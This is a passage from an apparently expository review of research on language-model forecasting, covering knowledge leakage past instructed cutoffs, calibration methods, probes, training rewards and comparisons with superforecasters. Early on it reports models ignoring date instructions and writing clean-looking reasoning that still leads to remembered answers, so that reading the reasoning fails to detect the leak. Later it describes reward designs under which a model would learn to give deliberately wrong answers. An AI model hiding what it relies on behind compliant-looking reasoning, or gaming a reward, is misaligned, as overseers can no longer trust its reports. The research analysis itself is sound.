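Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the written reasoning for facts from after the instructed date. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' texts and 98.2% of the others'. The reasoning models' texts were free of logical errors 99.4% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the others. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning teaches these models to write compliant reasoning that still leads to the remembered answer. They didn't test this explanation, and three models are too few to tell whether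 the training is responsible or these models know more. The evidence is stronger that reading the reasoning is a poor way to detect leakage, since nearly all the texts in both groups looked clean while a large gap remained.

Some of the published examples are less subtle. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered with complete certainty and cited the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications, which came after the cutoff date in its instructions. An example meant to show true ignorance is also doubtful. The question is whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentions a report from November 25, 2024. The model had evidently been trained on news from just before the deadline, and it did not follow the instruction.

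### Are the later questions just harder?

The two groups of questions come from different years, so part of the gap could reflect a difference in difficulty. To check this, Li and colleagues scored the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. The community scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011. They compare this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but 0.13 appears to be the gap without the instruction, because the gaps with it average about 0.071, which is still more than six times the community's difference.

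This check doesn't account for how far ahead the models had to forecast. People forecast each question soon after it opened, but the models were instructed to answer as if it were the start of 2023. The earlier questions were less than a year and a half after that date, and the later ones were at least two years after it. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably still do worse on the later questions, so leakage may not explain all of the remaining gap.

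Another control uses questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), so the questions were not hard for every model. On questions that came after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, at about 0.21 against 0.23, so DeepSeek's lead on the late-2024 questions doesn't come from being the better forecaster in general.

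But this is one pair of models from different developers, and only GPT-5.1 counts as a reasoning model. The paper gives neither the number of questions nor a confidence interval. Under its rule for dividing the questions, those from late 2024 belong to neither group, so it's unclear where they came from. The paper also dates DeepSeek's cutoff to December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another, which matters for questions that resolved in December.

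Even a larger comparison would have trouble separating leakage from recency. DeepSeek's training data included news from the autumn of 2024 that GPT-5.1's did not, and such news helps with forecasting even if it doesn't contain the outcome. Zhang and Stadie show that this effect can be large. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split these questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061, although no outcome could have been in their training data. DeepSeek's lead of 0.068 is only slightly larger.

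A sudden drop in accuracy right at the cutoff is better evidence, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. In Li and colleagues' quarterly results, GPT-5.1's Brier score worsens by about 0.13 around September 2024 and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 around January 2025. Each drop is near the model's own cutoff, which is hard to explain by question difficulty. However, quarterly averages are too coarse to tell a sudden drop from a steep decline. Leakage despite the instruction is very likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

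Zhang and Stadie looked for such drops in newer models. They compared GPT-5.5's retrospective forecasts with forecasts that older GPT-5 models had made live, and found a drop of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. Only 60 questions came before that date, and 339 came after it. In a separate comparison across developers, they found no significant drop at the cutoff of any of four models, including GPT-5.5, but this comparison could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

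### Remembering the outcome but not the details

A model's memory of an event is often imprecise. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) describes a model that correctly recalls that Anna Sawai won an Emmy for best drama actress but dates the ceremony to September 22 instead of September 15. The paper examines whether memory errors predict forecasting errors.

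They collected 1,300 Polymarket questions that resolved in 2023 and 2024, and 1,350 that were still open and due to close between September 2026 and the end of 2029. For each past question, four models gave a probability, reported whether they remembered the event and, if they did, gave the outcome and some supporting facts. A wrong outcome scored 0, a right outcome with clear factual errors 0.5, and a right outcome with correct facts 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the facts with web search. It was told to ignore date errors of only a few days, so the Emmy error would not have counted.

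Next, the researchers found the ten past questions most similar in wording to each question and looked at how well each model had recalled them. Better recall went with better forecasts. Going from a recall score of 0 to 1 on the ten similar questions corresponded to a Brier score 0.065 lower, when comparing models on the same question. What mattered most was the kind of failure:

| What the model recalled on the ten similar questions | Brier score, compared with right outcomes and false details |
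|---|---|
| Right outcomes, correct details | 0.015 higher (within chance) |
| Nothing | 0.066 higher |
| Wrong outcomes | 0.200 higher |

Each row assumes that all ten recalls were of the same kind, so one wrong outcome among the ten corresponds to an increase of about 0.02. Models that recalled right outcomes with false details did no worse than models that also got the details right. A factual mistake in an explanation therefore doesn't rule out leakage, since a model can misdate a ceremony and still recall who won.

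The paper presents recall as a guide to forecasts of the future, but its main result doesn't test that. The 0.065 figure comes from 4,897 forecasts on resolved questions from 2023 and 2024, and the models may remember the outcomes. So the result may only mean that a model that remembers one election well also remembers similar ones well. The open questions had no outcomes yet, so the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the market price. Better recall went with a smaller squared distance from the price, but a logarithmic measure showed no clear relationship.

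Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The analysis of open questions counts 1,897 separate markets, but the dataset has 1,350. The parts of the Brier score reported for Claude Opus 4.7 add up to 0.218, but the score itself is 0.102. Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate the effect of recall from the effect of having more training data on a subject.

### What the remedies cost

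Live questions give the strongest protection against leakage, but they can't be scored until the outcomes are known. A live score can still mislead if the model finds a prediction market's current price and copies it. Luck can also distort scores, because many outcomes in the same period depend on one event, such as a presidential election. A model that treats the likelier winner as certain will score very well if that candidate wins, and may beat a model that allowed for both results. With many models in the ranking, one will probably get lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

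Testing a model on events that resolved after its training cutoff avoids the wait for outcomes, but it leaves few questions, and mostly short-range ones. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, came out only about three months after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question, or starting from the release date, after which a fixed model can learn nothing new. For a recent model, either choice rules out most of the period that questions could come from. The questions also become unusable for any new model trained on later text.

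*Time Machine GPT* trains models only on text from before a chosen date, so they cannot answer questions about later events from memory. However, their results are weak evidence of how well a current commercial model forecasts.

A dated archive limits what the model can find, but not what it remembers. In FABench, the benchmark that supplied the 287 questions discussed earlier, Wang and colleagues combine such an archive with questions from after the cutoff. The archive holds about 20.1 million English news pages, all captured before July 1, 2026, and the last version before that date of 684 Wikipedia articles. Its search ranking uses statistics from these documents alone, which avoids the "wuhan" problem. The archive lacks many pages from companies, regulators and agencies.

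To fill that gap, FABench adds live web search and has a language model check whether the text of each page was public before July 1. The model doesn't see the question or the answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, and screening for all the experiments cost about $1,200. A second check ran the same model at a higher reasoning setting on 3,087 of the pages. It found later information in only 14 of the pages that had passed, but it may have missed the same things as the first check.

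The archive provides a better check on the web search. These are the average gains over answering without search, in points on the Brier Index:

| Source | Average gain for the eight models |
|---|---|
| Archive only | 2.7 |
| Screened web only | 3.5 |
| Both | 3.4 |

The archive can't contain later news, yet it gives almost four fifths of the gain from using both the archive and the web. Leaks through the screened web can therefore account for only a small part of the benefit of search. Some of the web's small lead over the archive must be legitimate, since it was largest on technology, health and culture, where company and industry pages matter most.

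There is little sign that the models had memorized the outcomes either. A model that had should have beaten the market price without search, but on the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, all eight did worse than the price by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With both sources, six came within 3 points of the price, above or below.

The individual cases also look like forecasting. Without search, the models gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.83 that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged in July. After finding reports of a split vote and rising inflation, they lowered it to 0.30 or less, and the bank raised the rate. Search corrected the models on 41 questions where they had on average done worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, and it misled them on 11 others. On another 76, they did worse than the constant forecast with or without search. Geopolitics was the only subject where using both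 sources lowered the average score, but it had just 15 questions.

FABench protects less well against questions that give away their answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some question writers could see the outcomes. The selection of prediction markets has the same flaw as the question about Queen Elizabeth. One market was on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by September 30, 2026. The benchmark accepts only markets that had resolved by September 16, and this one would still have been open without a release, so it could be included only if the answer was yes. The program that ran the GPT models also includes the real date in the prompt. Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions have this selection flaw, but they could remove it by keeping only questions whose deadlines had passed by September 16.

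## Whether the stated probabilities are calibrated, and how they are corrected

A model that has no leaked information can still give probabilities that are too high, too low or too cautious. Developers of forecasting systems therefore rarely use the model's first number. They ask the model several times, combine the answers and adjust the result. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a complete system of this kind, which they built at the investment firm Bridgewater around OpenAI's o3 model.

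### From a question to a final forecast

Suppose someone asks the AIA Forecaster in mid-March whether the dockworkers of Arvenna will be on strike on March 20. The system would work in five steps:

1. A copy of the model searches the news. It writes its own queries and decides what to look up next from what it has found.
2. It writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. Nine more copies do the same independently, so they may find different articles or start from different base rates.
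4. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for points on which the ten disagree and runs further searches to settle them. If it reaches a new forecast with high confidence, the system uses that. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten.
5. A fixed formula moves the result away from 0.5.

Averaging the forecasts lowers the Brier penalty whether or not there is a strike at the port. For example, four runs might give forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.3. If there is no strike, their mean Brier penalty is 0.125, while the averaged forecast has a penalty of 0.09. If there is a strike, the penalties are 0.525 and 0.49. The reduction is 0.035 in both cases because it equals the variance of the four forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

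They tested the system on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024:

| Stage | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.118 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| After the final adjustment | 0.1076 |

Without search, the average of ten runs scored 0.1230. The supervisor also helped only when it could search. When it only read the ten answers and wrote its own forecast, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average of those answers, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers.

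The supervisor's contribution to the final score of 0.1076 is less clear. In one passage, Alur and colleagues describe that score as the result of adjusting the plain average. If that is right, the supervisor did not measurably improve the score once the forecasts were adjusted.

### Platt scaling

The final step is a form of Platt scaling, a standard method for recalibrating probabilities. The version in the AIA Forecaster is

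adjusted forecast = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It raises the odds to the power *a* and converts the result back into a probability. Alur and colleagues set *a* to √3, about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. The averaged forecast of 0.3 for Arvenna has odds of 0.43. Raising them to the power 1.73 gives odds of 0.23, or a probability of 0.19.

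| Before | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The adjustment cuts the penalty from 0.09 to 0.035 if there is no strike and raises it from 0.49 to 0.66 if there is one. It lowers the average penalty if events forecast at 0.3 happen less than about 24% of the time, the midpoint between the old forecast and the new one. Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

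Averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5 for two general reasons. First, each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that makes a strike four times as likely as no strike. Each forecasts 0.8, so their average is also 0.8. But someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to 16 to 1 and forecast 0.94. Second, probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the right forecast is 0.95, a careless forecaster can be too high by at most 0.05 but too low by as much as 0.95, so random errors pull the average down.

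The first reason applies only weakly to ten runs of one model, because they share the same training and find many of the same articles. Alur and colleagues argue instead that language models hedge, probably because they are trained on human preferences. Their two examples are not very convincing. In one, o3 gave a probability of 0.60 that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but o3 had put the historical base rate at about 61%, so 0.60 was a reasonable forecast. In the other, o3 estimated a chance of over 99% that a swimming record would survive any given week, then lowered its forecast to 0.97 to cover unknowns. This was hedging, but the Paris Olympics were about to start, and swimmers often break records at the Olympics.

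### Correcting the model but not the people

The system's final score of 0.1076 was slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.1110, which was based on the median forecast of about eight people for each question. Alur and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable (*p* = 0.15). Only the system's forecasts were adjusted. Before the adjustment, it scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters.

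A comparison like this is unfair because a group's median can also be biased toward 0.5, and the same formula can correct it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this and also plot the results with both sides adjusted. The system still did better, even with the value of *a* that suited the superforecasters best, but they don't report a significance test for that comparison. That value was 1.72, almost exactly the one the system used. So the superforecasters' forecasts needed about as much correction as the theory suggests for any group, and people as well as language models can make forecasts that are too cautious.

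The system did less well on 1,610 harder questions from a heavily traded prediction market, where it scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106 (lower is better). A blend of the two with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, so including its forecasts still improved slightly on the price alone.

### The leak in the search results

The ForecastBench questions in the test all had past dates, and some searches returned information from after those dates. One search for a share price as of July 21, 2024, returned the July 2025 price from a live display on a web page. Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious results and then checked 502 results by hand. They estimate that about 1.65% of all results contained a leak.

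The true share was probably higher. Flagged results made up 16% of the sample checked by hand but 5% of all results, so the sample isn't representative. Of the 421 unflagged results in the sample, 9 contained a leak. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set would contain about 89 leaks, not the 26 the estimate assumes, and the overall share would be about 3%. This figure is rough because it depends on nine cases.

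Leaks may have only a small effect on the score. When Alur and colleagues replaced the forecast with 0.5 on every question where the language model had flagged at least five leaks, the Brier score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This check misses any leaks the model didn't flag. A live test in August 2025 avoided leaks, and the system scored 0.100 against 0.111 for the market price, but only 64 questions had resolved.

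How much a leak matters also depends on the model. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B replaced o3, 17% of the searches leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B appeared to have the best score until the researchers found that the leaks had caused it.

### Too cautious or too confident?

Other researchers find the opposite bias. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, asked several models to forecast 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. The forecasts were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.164 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on resolved Metaculus questions. All three overestimated how likely events were to happen. Events they gave about a 50% chance usually happened less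 often than that.

The AIA formula can't fix this last error, because it leaves 0.5 at 0.5. A fuller version of Platt scaling also multiplies the odds by a constant, which shifts all the forecasts up or down. If events forecast at 0.5 happen 35% of the time, a constant of 0.54 lowers those forecasts to 0.35.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the AIA forecasts are averages over ten runs with search, those of Dai and colleagues come from single runs without search, and the questions differ. But they show that a correction has to be fitted to a particular system and kind of question.

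There is little data on how well calibrated the newest models are when they forecast events. On FABench, GPT-6 Astra showed no clear sign of miscalibration, while Claude Opus 5.5 did worse. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on the tournament's 104 matches. All four were underconfident, meaning that the result they considered most likely happened more often than they predicted. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. With so few matches, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have an ECE of 0.08 by chance. The favorites also did unusually well in this tournament, which would make any sensible forecaster look underconfident.

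The evidence of overconfidence is clearer when models judge their own work. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a model's forecasts of whether it would solve open mathematical conjectures with its results. On 87 problems, the average forecast was 0.617, but the model solved only nine, or about 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than that of a constant forecast of 0.5, although its AUROC of 0.714 means it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved. The AIA formula would make these forecasts worse, since it would raise a forecast of 0.617 to 0.70.

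Calibration in question answering varies by developer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that larger models usually get better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation, but that newer models don't always beat older ones. The Brier score also rewards knowing more answers, so the larger models' advantage may not come entirely from better calibration.

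### Stated confidence, token probabilities and probes

All the probabilities so far are numbers that a model writes in its answer. Researchers can also calculate one from the model's internal workings.

One method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. For a yes-or-no question, researchers can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" where the answer begins and divide the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two. For longer answers, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

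A token probability measures how likely the model is to write a word, not how likely the event is. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains why the two should often differ. If a strike at Arvenna has a probability of 0.3, a model should write "No" every time to get as many answers right as possible. Its token probability for "No" would then be 1, although the chance of no strike is 0.7.

For all three models that Dai and colleagues compared, token probabilities were less calibrated than stated ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.265 for token probabilities and 0.119 for stated ones. They suggest that the model's own reasoning causes this, because after a paragraph arguing that a strike is unlikely, the model is almost certain to write "No". But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites results in both directions and shows that which method is better calibrated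 can depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

The other method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to make predictions from a model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would turn out right.

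Sarfati and colleagues worked mainly with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training for forecasting. It answers open-ended questions, such as which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offense, and states how confident it is in each answer. They trained the probe on about 52,000 such questions, then tested it on 302 others with ten answers each.

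Stated confidences below 50% were nearly calibrated, but those above 50% were much too high. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. Confidence also didn't fall as runs disagreed more. When the researchers made the model's output more random, the share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but the average confidence stayed near 50%.

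The probe was better calibrated, and so were similar probes on two other models:

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated and probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | both about 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 and 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 and 0.78 |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the models' activations contain a well-calibrated confidence that the stated numbers distort. The evidence for the Eternis model is weaker than it looks, because the probe was trained on thousands of resolved questions while the stated confidence was not corrected at all. The two had almost the same discrimination, so Platt scaling fitted to the same resolved questions might have removed most of the difference in calibration. The researchers don't report that comparison for forecasts. In a similar comparison on mathematics problems, using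 a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). They also seem to have picked the Eternis probe from several hundred candidates by its results on the test questions, which would make the probe look better than it is.

The GLM probes also had better discrimination than the stated confidence, and no rescaling of that confidence could close the gap. Some of the advantage came from cases where the model had already drafted its answer in the reasoning available to the probe. Without those cases, the advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash could be due to chance, but GLM-4.5-Air kept a clear advantage after a similar check.

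These are small or mid-sized models, and a probe needs activations, which the developers of the leading commercial models don't provide. The results also don't carry over directly to yes-or-no forecasts. Confidence in an open-ended answer is the probability that the model's own answer is right, so overconfidence means this probability is too high. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast of 0.05 can be as overconfident as one of 0.95.

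### Training on resolved outcomes

Developers can train the model on questions that have resolved instead of correcting its forecasts afterwards. The model answers each question many times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that earned a higher reward more likely. Calibration depends heavily on the choice of reward.

The usual reward for mathematics and coding is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this scheme, a model that gives a strike a probability of 0.3 does best by answering "No", and it gets the same reward whether it states a confidence of 51% or 100%. Training favors a model that commits fully to its best guess, so *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this reward will produce overconfident models. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) argues that it also encourages guessing.

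For yes-or-no events, the simplest way to correct miscalibration is to train the model with the negative Brier score as its reward, because its expected reward is then highest when it states its actual estimate of the probability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) does this with a 14-billion-parameter model. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward on questions that are still open when the model answers, which rules out leakage, and reports that forecasts improved over eight days of training. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that one 14-billion-parameter model trained on proper scores matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

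Open-ended questions need a reward for the answer as well as for the confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the two:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (*q* − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))²

Here *q* is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *c* of being right, the expected reward is *c*² − (*q* − *c*)². A model maximizes this by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating *q* = *c*, for an expected reward of *c*². Giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is lower whenever the model has some chance of being right.

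*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the log penalty would not work here because it has no upper limit. If the model had a 50% chance of being right and stated a confidence of 0.5, it would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 to the log penalty, for an average reward of −0.19. The deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0, so the model would learn to give it. Yes-or-no forecasts don't have this problem because the model states only a probability and has no separate answer to get wrong on purpose.

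Even a proper reward is noisy. Suppose a strike has a probability of 0.3. A forecast of 0.3 beats one of 0.4 by only 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.09. Whenever a strike happens, the worse forecast of 0.4 earns the higher reward. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of this noise by treating the answers to school mathematics problems as probabilities and rewarding a small model according to a single random outcome drawn with each probability. In one run the model learned almost as well as from the true answers, but in another it did little better than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

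Levy therefore used current Polymarket prices instead of outcomes as the target. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to match these prices, came closer to them than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This result is limited because Claude had not been trained on that task. A model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes.

Lee and colleagues raise a different problem, that a model can often earn the reward without reasoning well. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so poor reasoning will often still lead to the right one.

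### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Dai and colleagues train a second, much smaller model to correct the forecasting model's probabilities, without changing the forecasting model itself. This calibrator, based on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, takes the question and the first model's forecast as input. Unlike Platt scaling, it can correct two forecasts of 0.7 differently if the questions differ.

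The calibrator outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, built from Beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread shows how uncertain the calibrator is. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.20. The log penalty depends only on the mean, so outcomes alone can't teach the calibrator which spread to choose. Dai and colleagues also train it to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus. Polymarket has no individual forecasts, so they use the range of prices over time, a looser measure of disagreement.

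The calibrator was compared with Platt scaling and with two models that other researchers had trained on outcomes, OpenForecaster (based on Qwen3-8B) and Future-as-a-label (based on Qwen3-32B). The Kalshi questions come from a prediction market that supplied none of the calibrator's training data.

| Method | Metaculus and Polymarket: Brier | ECE | Kalshi: Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stated | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
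| with Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| OpenForecaster | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| with the calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3-32B, stated | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| with Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Future-as-a-label | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| with the calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Every method improved on the stated forecasts on the first set of questions. On Kalshi, however, Platt scaling made calibration worse for both models, and Future-as-a-label did worse than the Qwen model it came from. The mix of outcomes probably differs between the platforms, so a correction that lowers forecasts by the right amount on one can lower them too far on another. The AIA Forecaster also did slightly worse when Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to a different set of questions, scoring 0.1104 compared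 with 0.1076 for the fixed value of √3.

Dai and colleagues' calibrator had the best Brier score in all four comparisons, but its advantage is smaller when the model making the original forecasts is stronger. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, it improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, while simple Platt scaling reached 0.129. Given only the question and no forecast, the calibrator scored 0.140, better than Claude's uncorrected forecasts. Much of the correction therefore probably comes from learning how often each kind of question resolves Yes.

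## How accurate language models are beside human forecasters

The AIA Forecaster nearly tied with superforecasters in a retrospective test, and other systems have since had similar results in the main live comparisons, run by the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus. In 2026, neither organization found a clear difference between the best AI systems and its human experts. The institute's ForecastBench compares new systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. In Metaculus's tournaments, people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time.

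### How ForecastBench compares models with people

Each ForecastBench round now has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series using fixed templates. One, from September 2025, was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-meter individual medley a month later. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

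Bastani and colleagues wait 50 days after a system's first forecasts before ranking it, because they found that rankings based on fewer days aren't reliable. GPT-5 first took part on August 31, 2025, so it joined the leaderboard on October 20. They keep two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard ranks models without tools, extra training or market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows any aid, such as web search or a combination of several models, and its prompts include the market price.

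The comparison uses little human data. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions on July 21, 2024, and by August 2026 their score was based on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. The two types have equal weight in the overall score, so each of those market questions counts about nine times as much as a dataset question. Dominus is a pseudonym, so all the figures from this analysis still need checking, although the code is public.

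### From a clear lead to likely parity

When ForecastBench began, the superforecasters ranked first and the median forecast of ordinary members of the public ranked second, ahead of every language model. By October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd. The superforecasters still led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that of a constant forecast of 0.5, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would catch up with the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

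In January 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the gap at 0.017. Two outside entries, an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from Cassi AI, shared second place. Grok scored 0.102 and ranked above all the models that the institute had run itself. Adjusted scores, like the Brier Index, aren't comparable across dates, so Grok's score doesn't show that it was less accurate than GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 three months earlier. The superforecasters' score had also moved, to about 0.085.

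AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute announced overall parity in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was the most accurate AI entry, and the institute couldn't distinguish its accuracy from the superforecasters' (*p* = 0.41). The same was true of two entries from xAI (*p* = 0.16 and 0.15) and one from Google DeepMind (*p* = 0.14). Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

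This was earlier than most people had expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. None of these forecasts has been proved wrong yet, because beating that score is harder than matching it.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

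The *p*-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. So the gap is no evidence that either is better. But a small or noisy test can also give a high *p*-value when one is better.

Dominus's figures show roughly how noisy the comparison is. On market questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market price's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035), and Cassi's was 0.022 better (0.006 to 0.040). If these figures are right, Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.005, but the interval for that difference runs from about 0.02 in the superforecasters' favor to 0.03 in Cassi's. It therefore includes a superforecaster lead as large as the one they held over GPT-4.5 in October 2025, when nobody spoke of parity.

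To show that two forecasters are equally good, researchers must first choose the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then collect enough questions to rule out anything larger. If they chose 0.01, both sides would need about six times as many resolved market questions as they have now, or around 340 instead of 57 for the superforecasters. The institute calls parity likely and says that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with a lead for the models.

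### The human forecasts date from 2024

Most of the published objections come from Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts. Many of the AI entrants also sell their forecasts, so both sides have money at stake.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week after the announcement, objects that the human score is a snapshot from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment cites randomized research in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

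The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The complaint that the forecasters worked alone is only partly right, because the human score comes from the median of several people's forecasts, which brings some of the benefit of a team. But a median can't replace discussion, where one person may point out a fact that the others missed. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it appears not to have published any results yet. If that round has the same format, it will update the human forecasts but won't test how well superforecasters do as a team.

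### Many entries, some of them lucky

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to the February survey who predicted that, with enough tests, an AI system would eventually beat the human score by chance. The concern is reasonable, since ForecastBench had tested more than 500 entries by August 2026, according to Dominus's count.

Suppose twenty systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, by 0.01 on the Brier scale, and luck typically moves each system's score by 0.009. Each system then has about a 13% chance of appearing better than the superforecasters. If luck affected each system independently, the chance that at least one of the twenty appears better would be 94%. The actual chance would be lower, because the systems answer many of the same questions and tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

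However, luck is unlikely to explain the whole trend. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions. With so many, the result is less likely to be one entry's luck, although the entries aren't all independent, since the top three came from one company, Torchcast.

Cassi's results elsewhere are less impressive. An entry under its name came sixth among 173 AI systems in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, but on the 99 questions that Metaculus also put to ten professional forecasters, all ten finished ahead of it. Its average score was uncertain enough that some of the ten may have been no better, but the result is still evidence against the idea that Cassi's system had overtaken the best human forecasters.

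### Questions that suit machines

The institute agrees with its critics that dataset questions may favor language models, because answering them well mostly requires looking up data and working out base rates. It considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, since many require judgment about events without close precedents.

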